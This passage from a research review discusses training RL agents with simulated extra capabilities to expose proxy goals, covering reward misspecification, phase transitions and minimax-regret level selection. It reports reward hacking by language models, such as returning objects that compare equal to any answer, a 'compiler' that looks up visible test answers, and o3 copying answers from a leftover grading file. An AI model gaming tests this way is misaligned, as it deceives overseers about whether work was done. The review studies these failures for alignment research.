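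Expanded episodes shrink $G_T$ when they take the agent into new states where goals in the set favour different actions, and the agent learns the best action for the true goal. In the corridor, the relevant state has the agent in the middle and the coin on the left. If the trained agent walks left there, every goal that favours walking right drops out of the set.

The never-use escape is harder to see in these terms. An agent may try the action a few times early in training, so the state with the coin on the left counts as visited. Krakovna and Kramar assume optimal behaviour, so the trained agent would walk left in that state. But a real agent that had learned to avoid the action might reach the state too rarely to learn what to do there. If developers put it in that state, it would probably still go right.

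A smaller set of possible goals may not make the agent safer, for another reason. In this framework, a reward function assigns each state its own value, and a state where the extra action works is distinct from an otherwise identical state where it doesn't. What the agent learns about states of the first kind therefore doesn't formally constrain how it values states of the second kind. Training with the extra action helps in ordinary episodes only if the agent's goal treats both kinds of state alike. The agent could also learn to behave well only while it has the extra power.

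### Staying at the means

The 2022 group's remedy for an agent that has come to value a means for its own sake was to let it skip the means and go directly to the end. A model in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) suggests that letting the agent stay at the means would reveal more.

The model has three states, called common, means and end. In the common state, the agent receives a reward of 0 per step and can try to move to the means state. Each attempt succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. In the means state, the agent receives a reward of $-1$ per step and can either stay or move to the end state. In the end state, it receives a large reward $M$ and returns to the common state.

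The best policy is always to move on, and its average reward per step is

$$r_*=\frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}$$

With $M=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, this comes to about 0.97. Suppose the agent maximizes a proxy that matches the true reward except that it assigns 5 to the means instead of $-1$. Under this proxy, the agent collects about 1.03 per step if it keeps moving, because it spends nearly all its time waiting in the common state, and 5 per step if it stays at the means. It therefore stays at the means and receives a true reward of $-1$ at every step, the worst possible result in this environment.

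The mistake does not have to be large. With these numbers, any value above about 0.99 on the means is enough, which is less than a hundredth of the value of the end. Marklund and colleagues prove a more general version for any proxy that mixes the true reward $r$ with $V_*$, a measure of how much future reward a state leads to. Apart from its scale and starting point, such a proxy has the form

$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*$$

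If the share $\beta$ stays above a fixed minimum, however small, the agent ends up with $-1$ per step when $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. For a share of at least 0.1, the proof shows that $M$ above 900 and $\epsilon$ below about 0.033 are sufficient.

The agent in this model can stay at the means from the beginning. If it instead had to move on as soon as it arrived, the proxy and the true goal would call for the same policy, which is to keep trying to leave the common state, and no amount of ordinary training would distinguish them. Adding the option to stay creates a gap between them of $0.97-(-1)=1.97$ per step. An agent with the wrong goal would benefit from using this option, unlike the ability to move the coin. The ability to skip the means would be less revealing, because an agent that valued the means at 5 and the end at 100 would jump to the end, just as an agent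 with the true goal would.

If the agent has learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, it loses 1 unit of reward for each step it stays at the means, so training will push it to leave. Marklund and colleagues consider the case where the reward itself is wrong, and there an expanded episode would teach the agent to stay.

Such rewards can easily arise when developers learn them from people's choices. Someone may pick vegetables over ice cream for their health, even though they dislike the taste. A common way of learning rewards assumes that people choose what they enjoy now. Marklund and colleagues show that if people choose with the future in mind, this method can learn a state's long-run value instead of its reward. They cite an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward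 stayed on the top rung indefinitely, because it could keep collecting reward there, whereas reaching the key ended the level.

The constant $C$ in the definition of a distinguishing level measures only the distance from the best possible result, so it does not separate harmless failures, such as being stuck on a ladder, from serious ones. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes comparing an agent's results with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. By that standard, the corridor agent that misses its coin does no damage, since nobody would have collected the coin without it either. The agent that stays at the means does worse than one that never leaves the common state. To judge how much worse is catastrophic, the paper adds a second reference point, the value of a world whose course is unrelated to what people want. Developers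 could use the same comparison to decide which distinguishing situations to train on first.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that an agent's capability can determine whether a flawed objective is useful or disastrous. It studies agents that maximize a fixed reward for outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, the right limit on capability gives valuable results, and enough capability leads to catastrophe unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The proofs concern a wrong reward and an agent that maximizes it perfectly, so they apply only indirectly to an agent that learned a proxy from a correct reward. However, they support the premise that a goal can be harmless in a weak agent and dangerous in a strong one. The proofs also suggest a limit on training with extra simulated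 capabilities, because an agent that learns its goal this way can learn no more about what people want than the rewards in its training convey.

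## Measured effects of greater capability on proxy-driven failure

Training with simulated extra capabilities can expose a wrong goal only if that goal leads to worse behaviour once the agent can do more. Researchers have tested this mostly in systems with reward misspecification, where the reward is wrong. Greater capability often made the results worse, sometimes very suddenly. But several faulty rewards stayed harmless, and the most capable language models do not consistently cheat the most.

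### Why more optimization can start to hurt

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that under certain conditions an incomplete objective eventually does harm. In its model, the world has $L$ attributes that people value, and a machine's proxy objective covers only $J<L$ of them. People's utility $U(s)$ in a state $s$ rises with every attribute, while the proxy rises only with the attributes it covers. A constraint $C(s)\le 0$ limits how far the attributes can all rise at once.

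"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommender system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The machine maximizes only revenue and engagement quality. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose these two start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and no attribute can fall below zero. Utility starts at 16 and can rise to 20 as the machine shifts resources until all four attributes are at 5. If the machine continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement quality reach about 7.1 each and utility falls to 14.1. If the machine were too weak to go past the point where all four are at 5, its objective would seem good.

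The theorem requires that for every utility level $u$, the set

$$\{s : C(s)\le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s)\ge u\}$$

is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, a large enough change to the world in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on every attribute guarantee this, given some technical conditions. Then for any $u$, however low, a machine that fully optimizes the proxy ends up with utility no higher than $u$, as long as at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the recommender example, the floor of zero limits the damage.

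The theorem assumes a machine that optimizes a fixed objective forever, so it doesn't show how much capability is needed before outcomes get worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the machine can remain beneficial if it doesn't change the attributes its objective omits or, under further assumptions, if people update the objective often enough.

### Nine faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used four simulated environments to look for the point where trained agents begin to cause harm. One agent drives some of the cars on a highway, and another sets social-distancing rules during a COVID epidemic in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. The third gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the fourth flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

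The team wrote nine faulty rewards for these environments. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the wrong thing, and some covered only part of the environment. The team trained agents on a faulty reward, then scored them on a separate true reward.

Pan and colleagues raised capability mainly by enlarging the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. For five of the nine faulty rewards, true reward fell in larger networks. For four of those five, it fell sharply at a particular size, where the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour. The researchers call this a phase transition.

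| Environment | Fault in the reward | Lower true reward in larger networks? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
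| Epidemic | No weight on political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The count of five depends partly on whose goal the researchers took as the true one. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. Pan and colleagues scored this as a failure from the viewpoint of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, but many doctors would prefer the treatment with the lower risk.

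The clearest failure came from a highway where cars join from a ramp. The designers wanted short commutes, but they rewarded average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. For example, ten cars might all travel at 25 metres per second if one of them merges, while the other nine travel at 30 if it stays stopped on the ramp. Stopping that car raises the average speed from 25 to 27, even though its passengers never reach their destination. Testing only the small networks would not have revealed this failure.

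Pan and colleagues also raised capability in three other ways, each in one environment. In Riverraid, where the proxy reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, training for more steps first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Larger networks had not caused this decline under the same proxy, so whether a proxy's flaw shows up can depend on which capability grows.

When the agent in the traffic simulation could set a car's acceleration more precisely, the true reward fell while the faulty reward stayed about level. In the epidemic simulation, giving the agent better information through more random testing of the population slightly lowered the true reward and had no clear effect on the faulty one. Developers who watched only the faulty reward, which was used for training, would have missed both declines.

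### What this means for expanded episodes

Unlike agents with goal misgeneralization, these agents earned more reward by misbehaving, so further training would only have reinforced the misbehavior. The experiments therefore provide evidence about whether greater capability exposes a wrong objective, but not about whether expanded episodes can fix it.

The comparison between network sizes also tests the 2022 proposal only indirectly, because the team trained a separate agent at each size, while the proposal would give extra powers to a single agent. Finer control of a car is closer to an added capability, because it gives the agent more actions to choose from without changing the network.

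Even so, the sudden changes make it harder to decide how much capability to add. If a failure appears only above some threshold, an expansion that stops just below it won't reveal it. Developers could raise a capability in steps, but a run of good results doesn't rule out a threshold at the next step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, reaches a similar conclusion about testing a model partway through training. If a little more training or scale can produce a new capability, those tests give only limited assurance about the finished model.

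A close match between the two rewards in a weak agent also gives little assurance that a more capable agent won't exploit the fault. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues checked, the faulty and true rewards were positively correlated even in fully trained agents that exploited the fault. The team also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people had judged acceptable. Every detector in their main comparison scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing scores 50%.

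A faulty reward does not always lead to failure. In Riverraid, one faulty reward function gave the agent reward for staying alive and penalized shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. A good result in an expanded episode could therefore mean that the fault is harmless, or that the agent is still too weak to exploit it.

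Some Riverraid agents found a simulator bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the simulation kept running, so they could collect the reward for survival without shooting. They were exploiting the reward, but only through the bug. Episodes with added capabilities are especially prone to this problem because each capability needs new code. Before treating a strange strategy as evidence about an agent's goal, developers should fix any bug it relies on and run the episode again.

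### Larger language models and longer training

Language models provide more recent evidence, again mostly from faulty rewards. Reward hacking occurs when a model exploits a flaw in its reward or tests without doing the intended task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that reward hacking gets worse as models improve, because stronger optimization exploits the differences between a simple score and complex human aims. This argument is theoretical, and the measurements are more mixed.

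The cleanest comparison of model sizes is in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026). They trained Qwen2.5 models to solve programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. One loophole let a program return an object that compares as equal to any answer. The environment, reward and training budget were the same for every size. A program counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and under 10% on the full ones. By the end of training, the hack rate was 8% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion. Beigi and colleagues describe the pattern as a threshold, though three sizes are too few to locate one.

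Longer training also made the failure worse. The 14-billion-parameter model's pass rate on the full tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and later fell to 12%, while its pass rate on the faulty tests rose to 86%. Frequent hacking began only around step 164, so a developer who checked the model at step 100 would have missed it.

The researchers showed the model fixed solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the problem. Some versions of the model answered these questions well while hacking less than 5% of the time. Twenty training steps later, they were hacking 37% of the time. Developers might be able to use questions like these to detect that a model is close to a threshold before its behaviour shows it.

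The team also tried correcting a model that had already learned to hack. Eighty steps of training on the full tests cut its hack rate from 40% to 3%, but the model still answered the questions about loopholes as well as before. When the team restored the faulty reward, the model was hacking frequently again within 22 steps.

Models can learn to exploit a flawed reward at different speeds and still end up exploiting it about equally often. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes a test in which versions of Llama-3.1-8B received a large bonus for using the word "absolutely". Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering exploited the bonus sooner, but both kinds were using the word almost every time by the end of 100 training steps. A short run with extra simulated capabilities might have made the models without written reasoning look safer than they were.

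Identical training can also affect similar models differently. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers fine-tuned several models on examples, applied reinforcement learning, and then tested them on a separate set of programming problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's hacking rate rose from 4% before fine-tuning to 41% after reinforcement learning, while the similarly sized Qwen3-8B ended at 17%. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that the step at which hacking takes over varies substantially even between repeated runs of the same training, and that a model's initial hacking rate alone doesn't determine it. A single run in which hacking doesn't take over is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

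### When more capable models cheat less

But some results show less proxy-driven failure in more capable models. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with visible tests of individual features and hidden tests that combined them. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden test results was smaller.

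Zhao and colleagues treat that gap as a measure of reward hacking, but lack of skill also contributes to it. An agent that honestly tries to build a database but can't make its features work together will also have a large gap. Some cases were clearly deliberate, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests. But the average gap could shrink as models improve, even if they deliberately cheated just as often.

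*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured cheating more directly, by logging what 13 models did in tasks that offered shortcuts. In one case, OpenAI's o3 found a leftover grading file and copied the answers from it. Every model had the same tasks and tools, but the models differed in many other ways. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks (88.5% and 87.9%), but o3 exploited a shortcut in 11.8% of its standard runs and Opus in none.

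Training methods may explain more of this difference than skill does. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training on text, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning and V3's mainly on worked examples. R1-Zero exploited shortcuts 13.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% for V3. Because all of their later training differed, the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

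*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on 20 coding tasks and examined Claude Opus 4.8 separately. It concluded that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users had reported in earlier ones, a broad conclusion to draw from one model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, does not infer a general effect of scale from differences in hacking rates between models, because studies differ in what they count as a hack and in whether models can see the tests.

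The difficulty of the task relative to the model's ability has a more consistent effect. When Thaman made the tasks harder but left the same shortcuts available, exploit rates rose for all 13 models. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.2% for Opus 4.5, although the increase for Opus 4.5 is small enough that it could be chance. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports the same trend for most of the five models it tested in text games, and in *Coding or Cheating?* more models attempted hacks on tasks near the limit of their abilities.

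An added capability could therefore hide a proxy goal by making the intended task easier. For example, a coding agent with a much better debugger might have little reason to tamper with its tests, whereas write access to those tests would make cheating easier without making the task easier. Developers who want to expose a proxy goal should choose capabilities that help the agent reach the proxy more than they help it do the intended task.

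## Building expanded environments for reinforcement learning agents

To try the 2022 proposal, designers would have to turn it into a training procedure. For a coin-collecting agent, that procedure might look like this:

```
proxies = goals the agent might learn instead of "get the coin"
powers  = capabilities that separate at least one proxy from the coin
train_powers, test_powers = split(powers)

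repeat:
    layout = choose_level()
    power  = one of train_powers with probability p, otherwise none
    run one episode:
        the agent sees the grid and the actions it can use now
        the agent picks an action and the simulator applies it
        reward = 1 if the agent touches a coin, otherwise 0
        if it has a power, add a small bonus for unfamiliar outcomes
    discard the episode if nobody can say what it should have earned
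    update the policy
    record the return and how often the agent used the power

for each power in test_powers:
    apply its effect to new layouts, with no further training
    record whether the agent goes for the coin or for a proxy
```

Researchers have studied several of these steps separately.

### Choosing proxies and capabilities

The list of proxies can start with guesses. Like Langosco and colleagues, the forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* treats simplicity as a clue to which proxy an agent may learn. In CoinRun, "go to the end of the level" is simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end", and a network could probably represent it with fewer neurons. Simplicity is only a rough guide because maze agents that differed only in their random seed learned different colour proxies.

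Software can also propose candidate reward functions. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) first trained an ordinary agent in *CoinRun* with the coin always at the right-hand end. On 50,000 new levels with the coin in random places, it got the coin 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right. The team then let a different agent explore 50 levels with displaced coins, without any reward. An algorithm called ACE compared these levels with the rewarded ones and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person had to choose between them only once, and could do so by looking at an example image for each. After more training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin 71.7% of the time.

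ACE is proprietary to Armstrong's company, so outsiders can't easily check or reuse it. Its task was also made easier because the 50 unrewarded levels already contained displaced coins. Designers who don't know what to displace could try collecting images from episodes in which the agent uses added capabilities, but nobody seems to have tested whether this would produce useful candidates.

Designers who have a list of proxies can test a capability before training an agent. They write a program that finds the best route for a proxy, run it with and without the capability, and compare how often it collects the coin. When several routes satisfy the proxy equally well, the program should take one that misses the coin, since a trained agent might do the same. If a capability never changes the result, it isn't worth building.

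### When the agent has the capability

A policy network normally has one output for each action, so the extra action needs an output from the start. When the agent lacks the capability, the simulator can ignore the action or remove it from the choices.

Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets*, worked out the theory for agents whose available actions vary randomly. Their motivating example was online advertising, where an ad may be unavailable because its campaign has run out of money. In their model, each time the agent reaches a state $s$, the environment randomly draws the set of available actions $A$, with probabilities that may depend on $s$ but not on anything that happened earlier.

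The obvious approach is to treat the pair $(s,A)$ as the state. With ten actions that come and go, each original state would become up to $2^{10}=1{,}024$ states. Boutilier and colleagues prove that the agent can manage with far less. The long-run value of taking an action doesn't depend on which other actions were available at that moment, so a best policy is just a ranked list of actions for each state. The agent takes the highest-ranked action it can. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$, needs one small change:

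$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a)+\eta\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'\in A'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $\eta$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The maximum runs over $A'$, the actions available in the next state, whereas ordinary Q-learning uses all actions. The simulator must therefore record which actions were available at each step. Under the usual conditions, the estimates converge to the correct values.

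This result supports redrawing the extra action's availability at every step, because an optimal policy can then rank the agent's ordinary actions the same way whether or not the extra one is available. If designers set availability once per episode, as in the pseudocode, availability at each step depends on the past and the model no longer applies directly. They can fix this by including the episode type in the state, but the agent can then learn one ranking for expanded episodes and another for ordinary ones.

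Redrawing at every step may lead an agent to make plans that depend on having the power. Boutilier and colleagues give an example with two states. In the first, the agent can stay or go to the second, and it earns 1/2 either way. In the second, it has to return, and it earns 1 if a special action is available and 0 if not. Going is worthwhile only if the special action is available more than half the time. If designers train with a probability of 0.6, going back and forth earns $(0.5+0.6)/2=0.55$ per step, compared with 0.5 for staying, so the agent learns to go. In deployment, without the special action, the same policy earns 0.25 per step, half of what the agent would get by staying.

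A commenter on *Inner Alignment via Superpowers* warned that an agent able to move the coin or teleport anywhere would learn to use that power to get the coin and end the episode. It would never learn ordinary skills, so it would fail as soon as the designers took the power away. The commenter suggested making the superpowers weaker.

The group's answer was its "imagination mode", in which extra actions have random effects. The agent would enter this mode at random times, perhaps halfway through a game, and get a limited number of extra actions. Each action would keep its own effect until the mode ended. The agent couldn't memorize what each action did, so it would have to judge actions by their consequences. It would still need ordinary skills for the rest of the game.

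The random timing seems enough to meet the objection. In a routing problem on a map of the San Francisco Bay Area, Boutilier and colleagues found that the best policy kept more alternative routes available when a bridge was open less often. An agent that only occasionally has a power should likewise benefit from learning to manage without it. The random effects are harder to defend for simple agents. They make sense if the agent can predict the result of an action before taking it, as the group assumed, but a PPO agent without memory cannot know what an extra action will do this time.

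### Making sure the capability gets used

In the five-cell corridor, an agent that used its extra capability in fewer than a tenth of expanded episodes could keep its proxy goal, so designers need a way to make agents use the capability more often. They can add a reward bonus, but it should reward unfamiliar outcomes, because an agent rewarded for the action itself may simply repeat it. They can also have the simulator take the extra action in some episodes, which puts the agent in the resulting situation whether or not it would have taken that action itself.

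A commenter on *Inner Alignment via Superpowers* questioned why the agent should choose its powers at all. Designers have to build the powers in simulation anyway, so they could apply every power at random across many environments. Letting the agent choose might be more efficient, but it didn't seem qualitatively different to the commenter. Gillen largely conceded this for agents without a world model. He thought the case for choice was stronger for an agent with one, because it could use its powers inside the model it already plans with. A later increase in its real abilities would then be a smaller change from what it had trained on.

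For agents without a world model, both methods can reach the same situations, as the commenter says, but at very different rates. In a 13 by 13 grid where each cell can hold one of five things, a random rewrite puts something yellow in a particular cell once in 845 tries. If any of twenty cells would do, the rate rises to about one in 42, which is no obstacle in a fast simulator. But a situation that takes two specific rewrites comes up only once in about 714,000 tries. An agent that has learned to seek yellow things, and has learned to make them, would produce that situation whenever it had the power. The advantage of letting the agent choose its rewrites should therefore grow as the revealing situations get more elaborate.

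If designers apply changes at random, the agent can't avoid them and doesn't need to practice a new action. This method is therefore better for a proxy that one simple change would expose, such as "go right" when the coin can move. Designers who expect more complicated proxies could use both methods.

### Selecting levels by regret

Neither method directs training towards the levels where the agent is doing badly. An adversary can do that. In this setting, an adversary is a second program that picks training levels, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* has it pick those with the most regret. Regret is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return that the policy gets:

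$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

If the agent ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, its regret is high in levels where the cheese is elsewhere. The adversary selects those levels without being told what the proxy goal is, even if they were rare to begin with.

The agent's aim is to make its worst-case regret as small as possible. Writing $\Lambda$ for a mixture of levels, it looks for a policy that achieves

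$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda)$$

The paper's second theorem says that if a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum, its return in deployment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, for every mixture of levels that it might face there. The proof is short. Since the agent can see which level it is in, a single policy can be best on all of them, so the minimum is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum therefore satisfies

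$$G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})\ \le\ \max_{\Lambda}G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda)\ \le\ \varepsilon$$

In the earlier example, where an agent could lose more than 0.72 in deployment, keeping its worst-case regret within 0.005 of the minimum would limit the loss to 0.005. This limit doesn't depend on the share of distinguishing levels in ordinary training.

The guarantee covers only levels the adversary could have picked. If a level includes both a layout and a capability, the guarantee also covers an agent that later gains that capability, provided the capability works as it did in the simulator. It doesn't cover capabilities the designers left out. If the deployed agent will never have the capability, the theorem gives no reason to simulate it, because low regret on every ordinary layout already guarantees good results in ordinary deployment. The argument for expanded levels is then a practical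 one, that real training never finds the ideal policy and the extra levels might bring the trained policy closer to it.

The guarantee also weakens if the agent can't see which level it is in. Suppose walls are passable in some episodes and solid in others, and the agent must choose a route without knowing which. Going straight earns 0.9 if the walls are passable and 0.5 if they are solid, and going around earns 0.7 either way. An agent that goes straight half the time has an expected regret of 0.1 in both cases, and no policy has a lower worst case. This agent satisfies the minimax criterion but still loses 0.1 on average in ordinary episodes, where the walls are always solid. Designers can avoid this by showing the agent which capabilities it has.

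An adversary that picks levels with the lowest return would do much worse than one that picks levels with high regret, because it favours levels that nobody can solve. Those levels have no regret, since the best possible return on them is zero. In a maze experiment with such an adversary, about 80% of the levels it stored were unsolvable in most runs, and the agents learned little even about ordinary levels.

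### PLR and ACCEL

Nobody can search all levels for the one with the most regret, so practical methods approximate the adversary. Prioritized level replay (PLR) keeps a store of levels (4,096 in these experiments). In some rounds it samples new levels, runs the agent on them without training, and stores those with the highest estimated regret. In other rounds it trains the agent on levels from the store and updates their regret estimates.

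PLR can only store a level after sampling it. ACCEL also makes small random edits, such as adding a wall or moving the starting point, to levels the agent has just trained on, and keeps the edited versions if their regret is high. One rare but useful level can then produce many variants.

Both methods need an estimate of regret, which requires knowing the best possible return on a level. The usual estimate of that return is the highest one the agent has achieved on the level. To see how much a better estimate would help, the researchers also computed the exact best return with a route-finding program, which is feasible in a small maze.

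### Three mazes

The experiments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* put a mouse in mazes of 13 by 13 cells with randomly placed walls. Each task had one kind of level on which the proxy worked and another on which it usually failed.

| Task | True goal | Proxy | Levels where the proxy works | Levels where it usually fails | Share of failing levels that random sampling needed |
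|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

The team trained agents with PPO and varied the share of levels that distinguish the true goal from the proxy, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. When levels were sampled at random and this share was too low, agents did well on the usual levels but pursued the proxy on the distinguishing ones. CoinRun agents had needed only 2%, so a share that works in one task may be far too small in another.

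Regret-based methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner task, a 1% share of these levels was enough for all of them, and some needed less. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three tasks at every nonzero share the team tried. PLR with estimated regret was the weakest regret-based method.

The exception was keys and chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random sampling. With only three chests in the maze, the agent seldom got a high return by luck. Its best past return was therefore well below the best possible one, so the regret estimate was much too low on the levels that mattered. ACCEL's edits then seem to have made this worse by filling the store with variants of the wrong levels.

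Training longer on randomly sampled levels was a poor substitute for selecting levels by regret. In the dish task, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing levels, training with random sampling gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. When the share was lower, 1.5 billion steps of random sampling didn't match what most regret-based methods had achieved in 200 million. However, the regret-based runs took about twice as long for the same number of steps, roughly 80 minutes on one graphics processor compared with 40 for random sampling.

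The thresholds also depend on details of the simulator. In the dish task, the researchers encouraged the proxy by feeding the dish's position to the network through six input channels and the cheese's through one. When they reduced the dish to one channel as well, even random sampling was fairly robust at small shares. Designers who add a capability can easily introduce a similar bias, for example by marking the cells it affects with a bright new symbol.

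In another set of runs, the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, but ACCEL's edits could move the cheese anywhere, so ACCEL could create the missing levels and prevent the failure. These runs come closest to testing powers that the environment applies, because an edit that moves the cheese has the same effect as a "move the coin" power used at random. But the mouse had the same four moves in every level, so the results don't show whether an agent would learn the right goal by using extra powers of its own.

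Adding capabilities would probably make regret harder to interpret. An agent has high regret on an expanded level if it uses its power to pursue a proxy, but also if it hasn't learned to use the power well. The adversary can't distinguish these cases, so early in training it might mostly select levels that teach the agent to teleport. The usual estimate of regret can also be too low. If the agent has never used a power successfully, its best past return is one it earned without the power, so the adversary estimates little regret and drops the level, much as it misjudged the chests. Designers could reduce both problems by letting the agent practise each power before the adversary starts selecting levels.

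### Rewards in unfamiliar states

All of these methods rely on a correct reward, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* acknowledges that rewards may be wrong in unusual levels. This wasn't a problem in the paper's mazes, where finding the cheese was the goal wherever the cheese was, but reward errors are much more likely when an agent can rewrite its environment.

Suppose the programmers of a coin game reward the agent when the coin disappears from the board. This works in ordinary episodes, because the coin disappears only when the agent touches it. Once the agent can rewrite cells, it can delete the coin without touching it and collect the same reward. The expanded episodes would then teach it to delete coins, introducing a fault that ordinary training didn't have.

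Selecting levels by regret could amplify the mistake, because the adversary computes regret from the reward as written. If the agent deletes a coin once by accident and gets full reward sooner than usual, its best return on that level goes up. Its typical return is now low by comparison, so PLR replays the level until the agent deletes coins reliably.

Rewarding the agent for touching a coin fixes this fault but leaves others. An agent that can rewrite cells could keep creating coins under its own feet. The 2022 group wanted created coins to count, since rewarding them would teach the agent that colour doesn't matter. Designers who want a robot to fetch an existing object would not want created objects to count. Neither had any reason to decide this before adding the power to rewrite cells, so by default the outcome will depend on code written without the question in mind.

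For each capability, designers should therefore list the new kinds of state it makes reachable and decide how much reward each should earn. A program that uses the capability to get as much reward as possible can help them find cases they missed. If people can't agree on the right reward for an episode, designers can drop it from training, as the pseudocode does. But strange episodes are often the ones that separate a proxy from the true goal, so if designers drop too many, the training set will again have hardly any situations that distinguish the two.

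Developers may be able to keep some of these episodes by treating the reward as uncertain. Armstrong and colleagues also trained a "prudent" agent on the average of their two candidate reward functions, without asking anyone which was right. It got the coin 65.4% of the time, about midway between the ordinary agent and the one given the human's answer. Averaging worked because the agent could visit both the coin and the end of the level. If one candidate rewarded deleting coins and the other rewarded keeping them, averaging would not help, and someone would have to choose between them.

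### Capabilities kept for testing

The last step is to test the agent with the capabilities that the designers held back from training. These should expose the same proxies in a different way, because an agent that trained with teleporting may have learned only where not to teleport, and a test with more teleporting wouldn't show this.

The agent hasn't practised with the held-back capabilities, so it is simpler for the simulator to apply their effects. The designers can move the coin or paint a few cells yellow before the episode starts and see where the agent goes.

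This doesn't work for powers such as teleporting, where the agent's choice of destination reveals its goal. The agent must practise these on levels that won't correct its goal. If the designers suspect that it is heading for the top right corner rather than the coin, they can let it learn to teleport with the coin always in that corner, so the same jump satisfies both goals. Then they move the coin and turn off training.

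## Adding capabilities inside a learned world model

An agent with a world model already has its own simulator, and the 2022 group wanted such an agent to use its extra powers only inside that simulator. The agent could then practise with powers that would be unsafe to give it in the real world, and designers would not have to build a separate simulated world for each power.

### Planning by imagined steps

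MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, plans in this way. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three learned functions:

$$z_0=h(o),\qquad (r_{i+1},z_{i+1})=g(z_i,a_i),\qquad (p_i,v_i)=f(z_i)$$

The function $h$ turns the agent's observation $o$ into an internal state $z_0$, a long list of numbers. Given an internal state and a possible action, $g$ predicts the reward and the next internal state. From any internal state, $f$ estimates which actions are promising ($p$) and how much reward is still to come ($v$).

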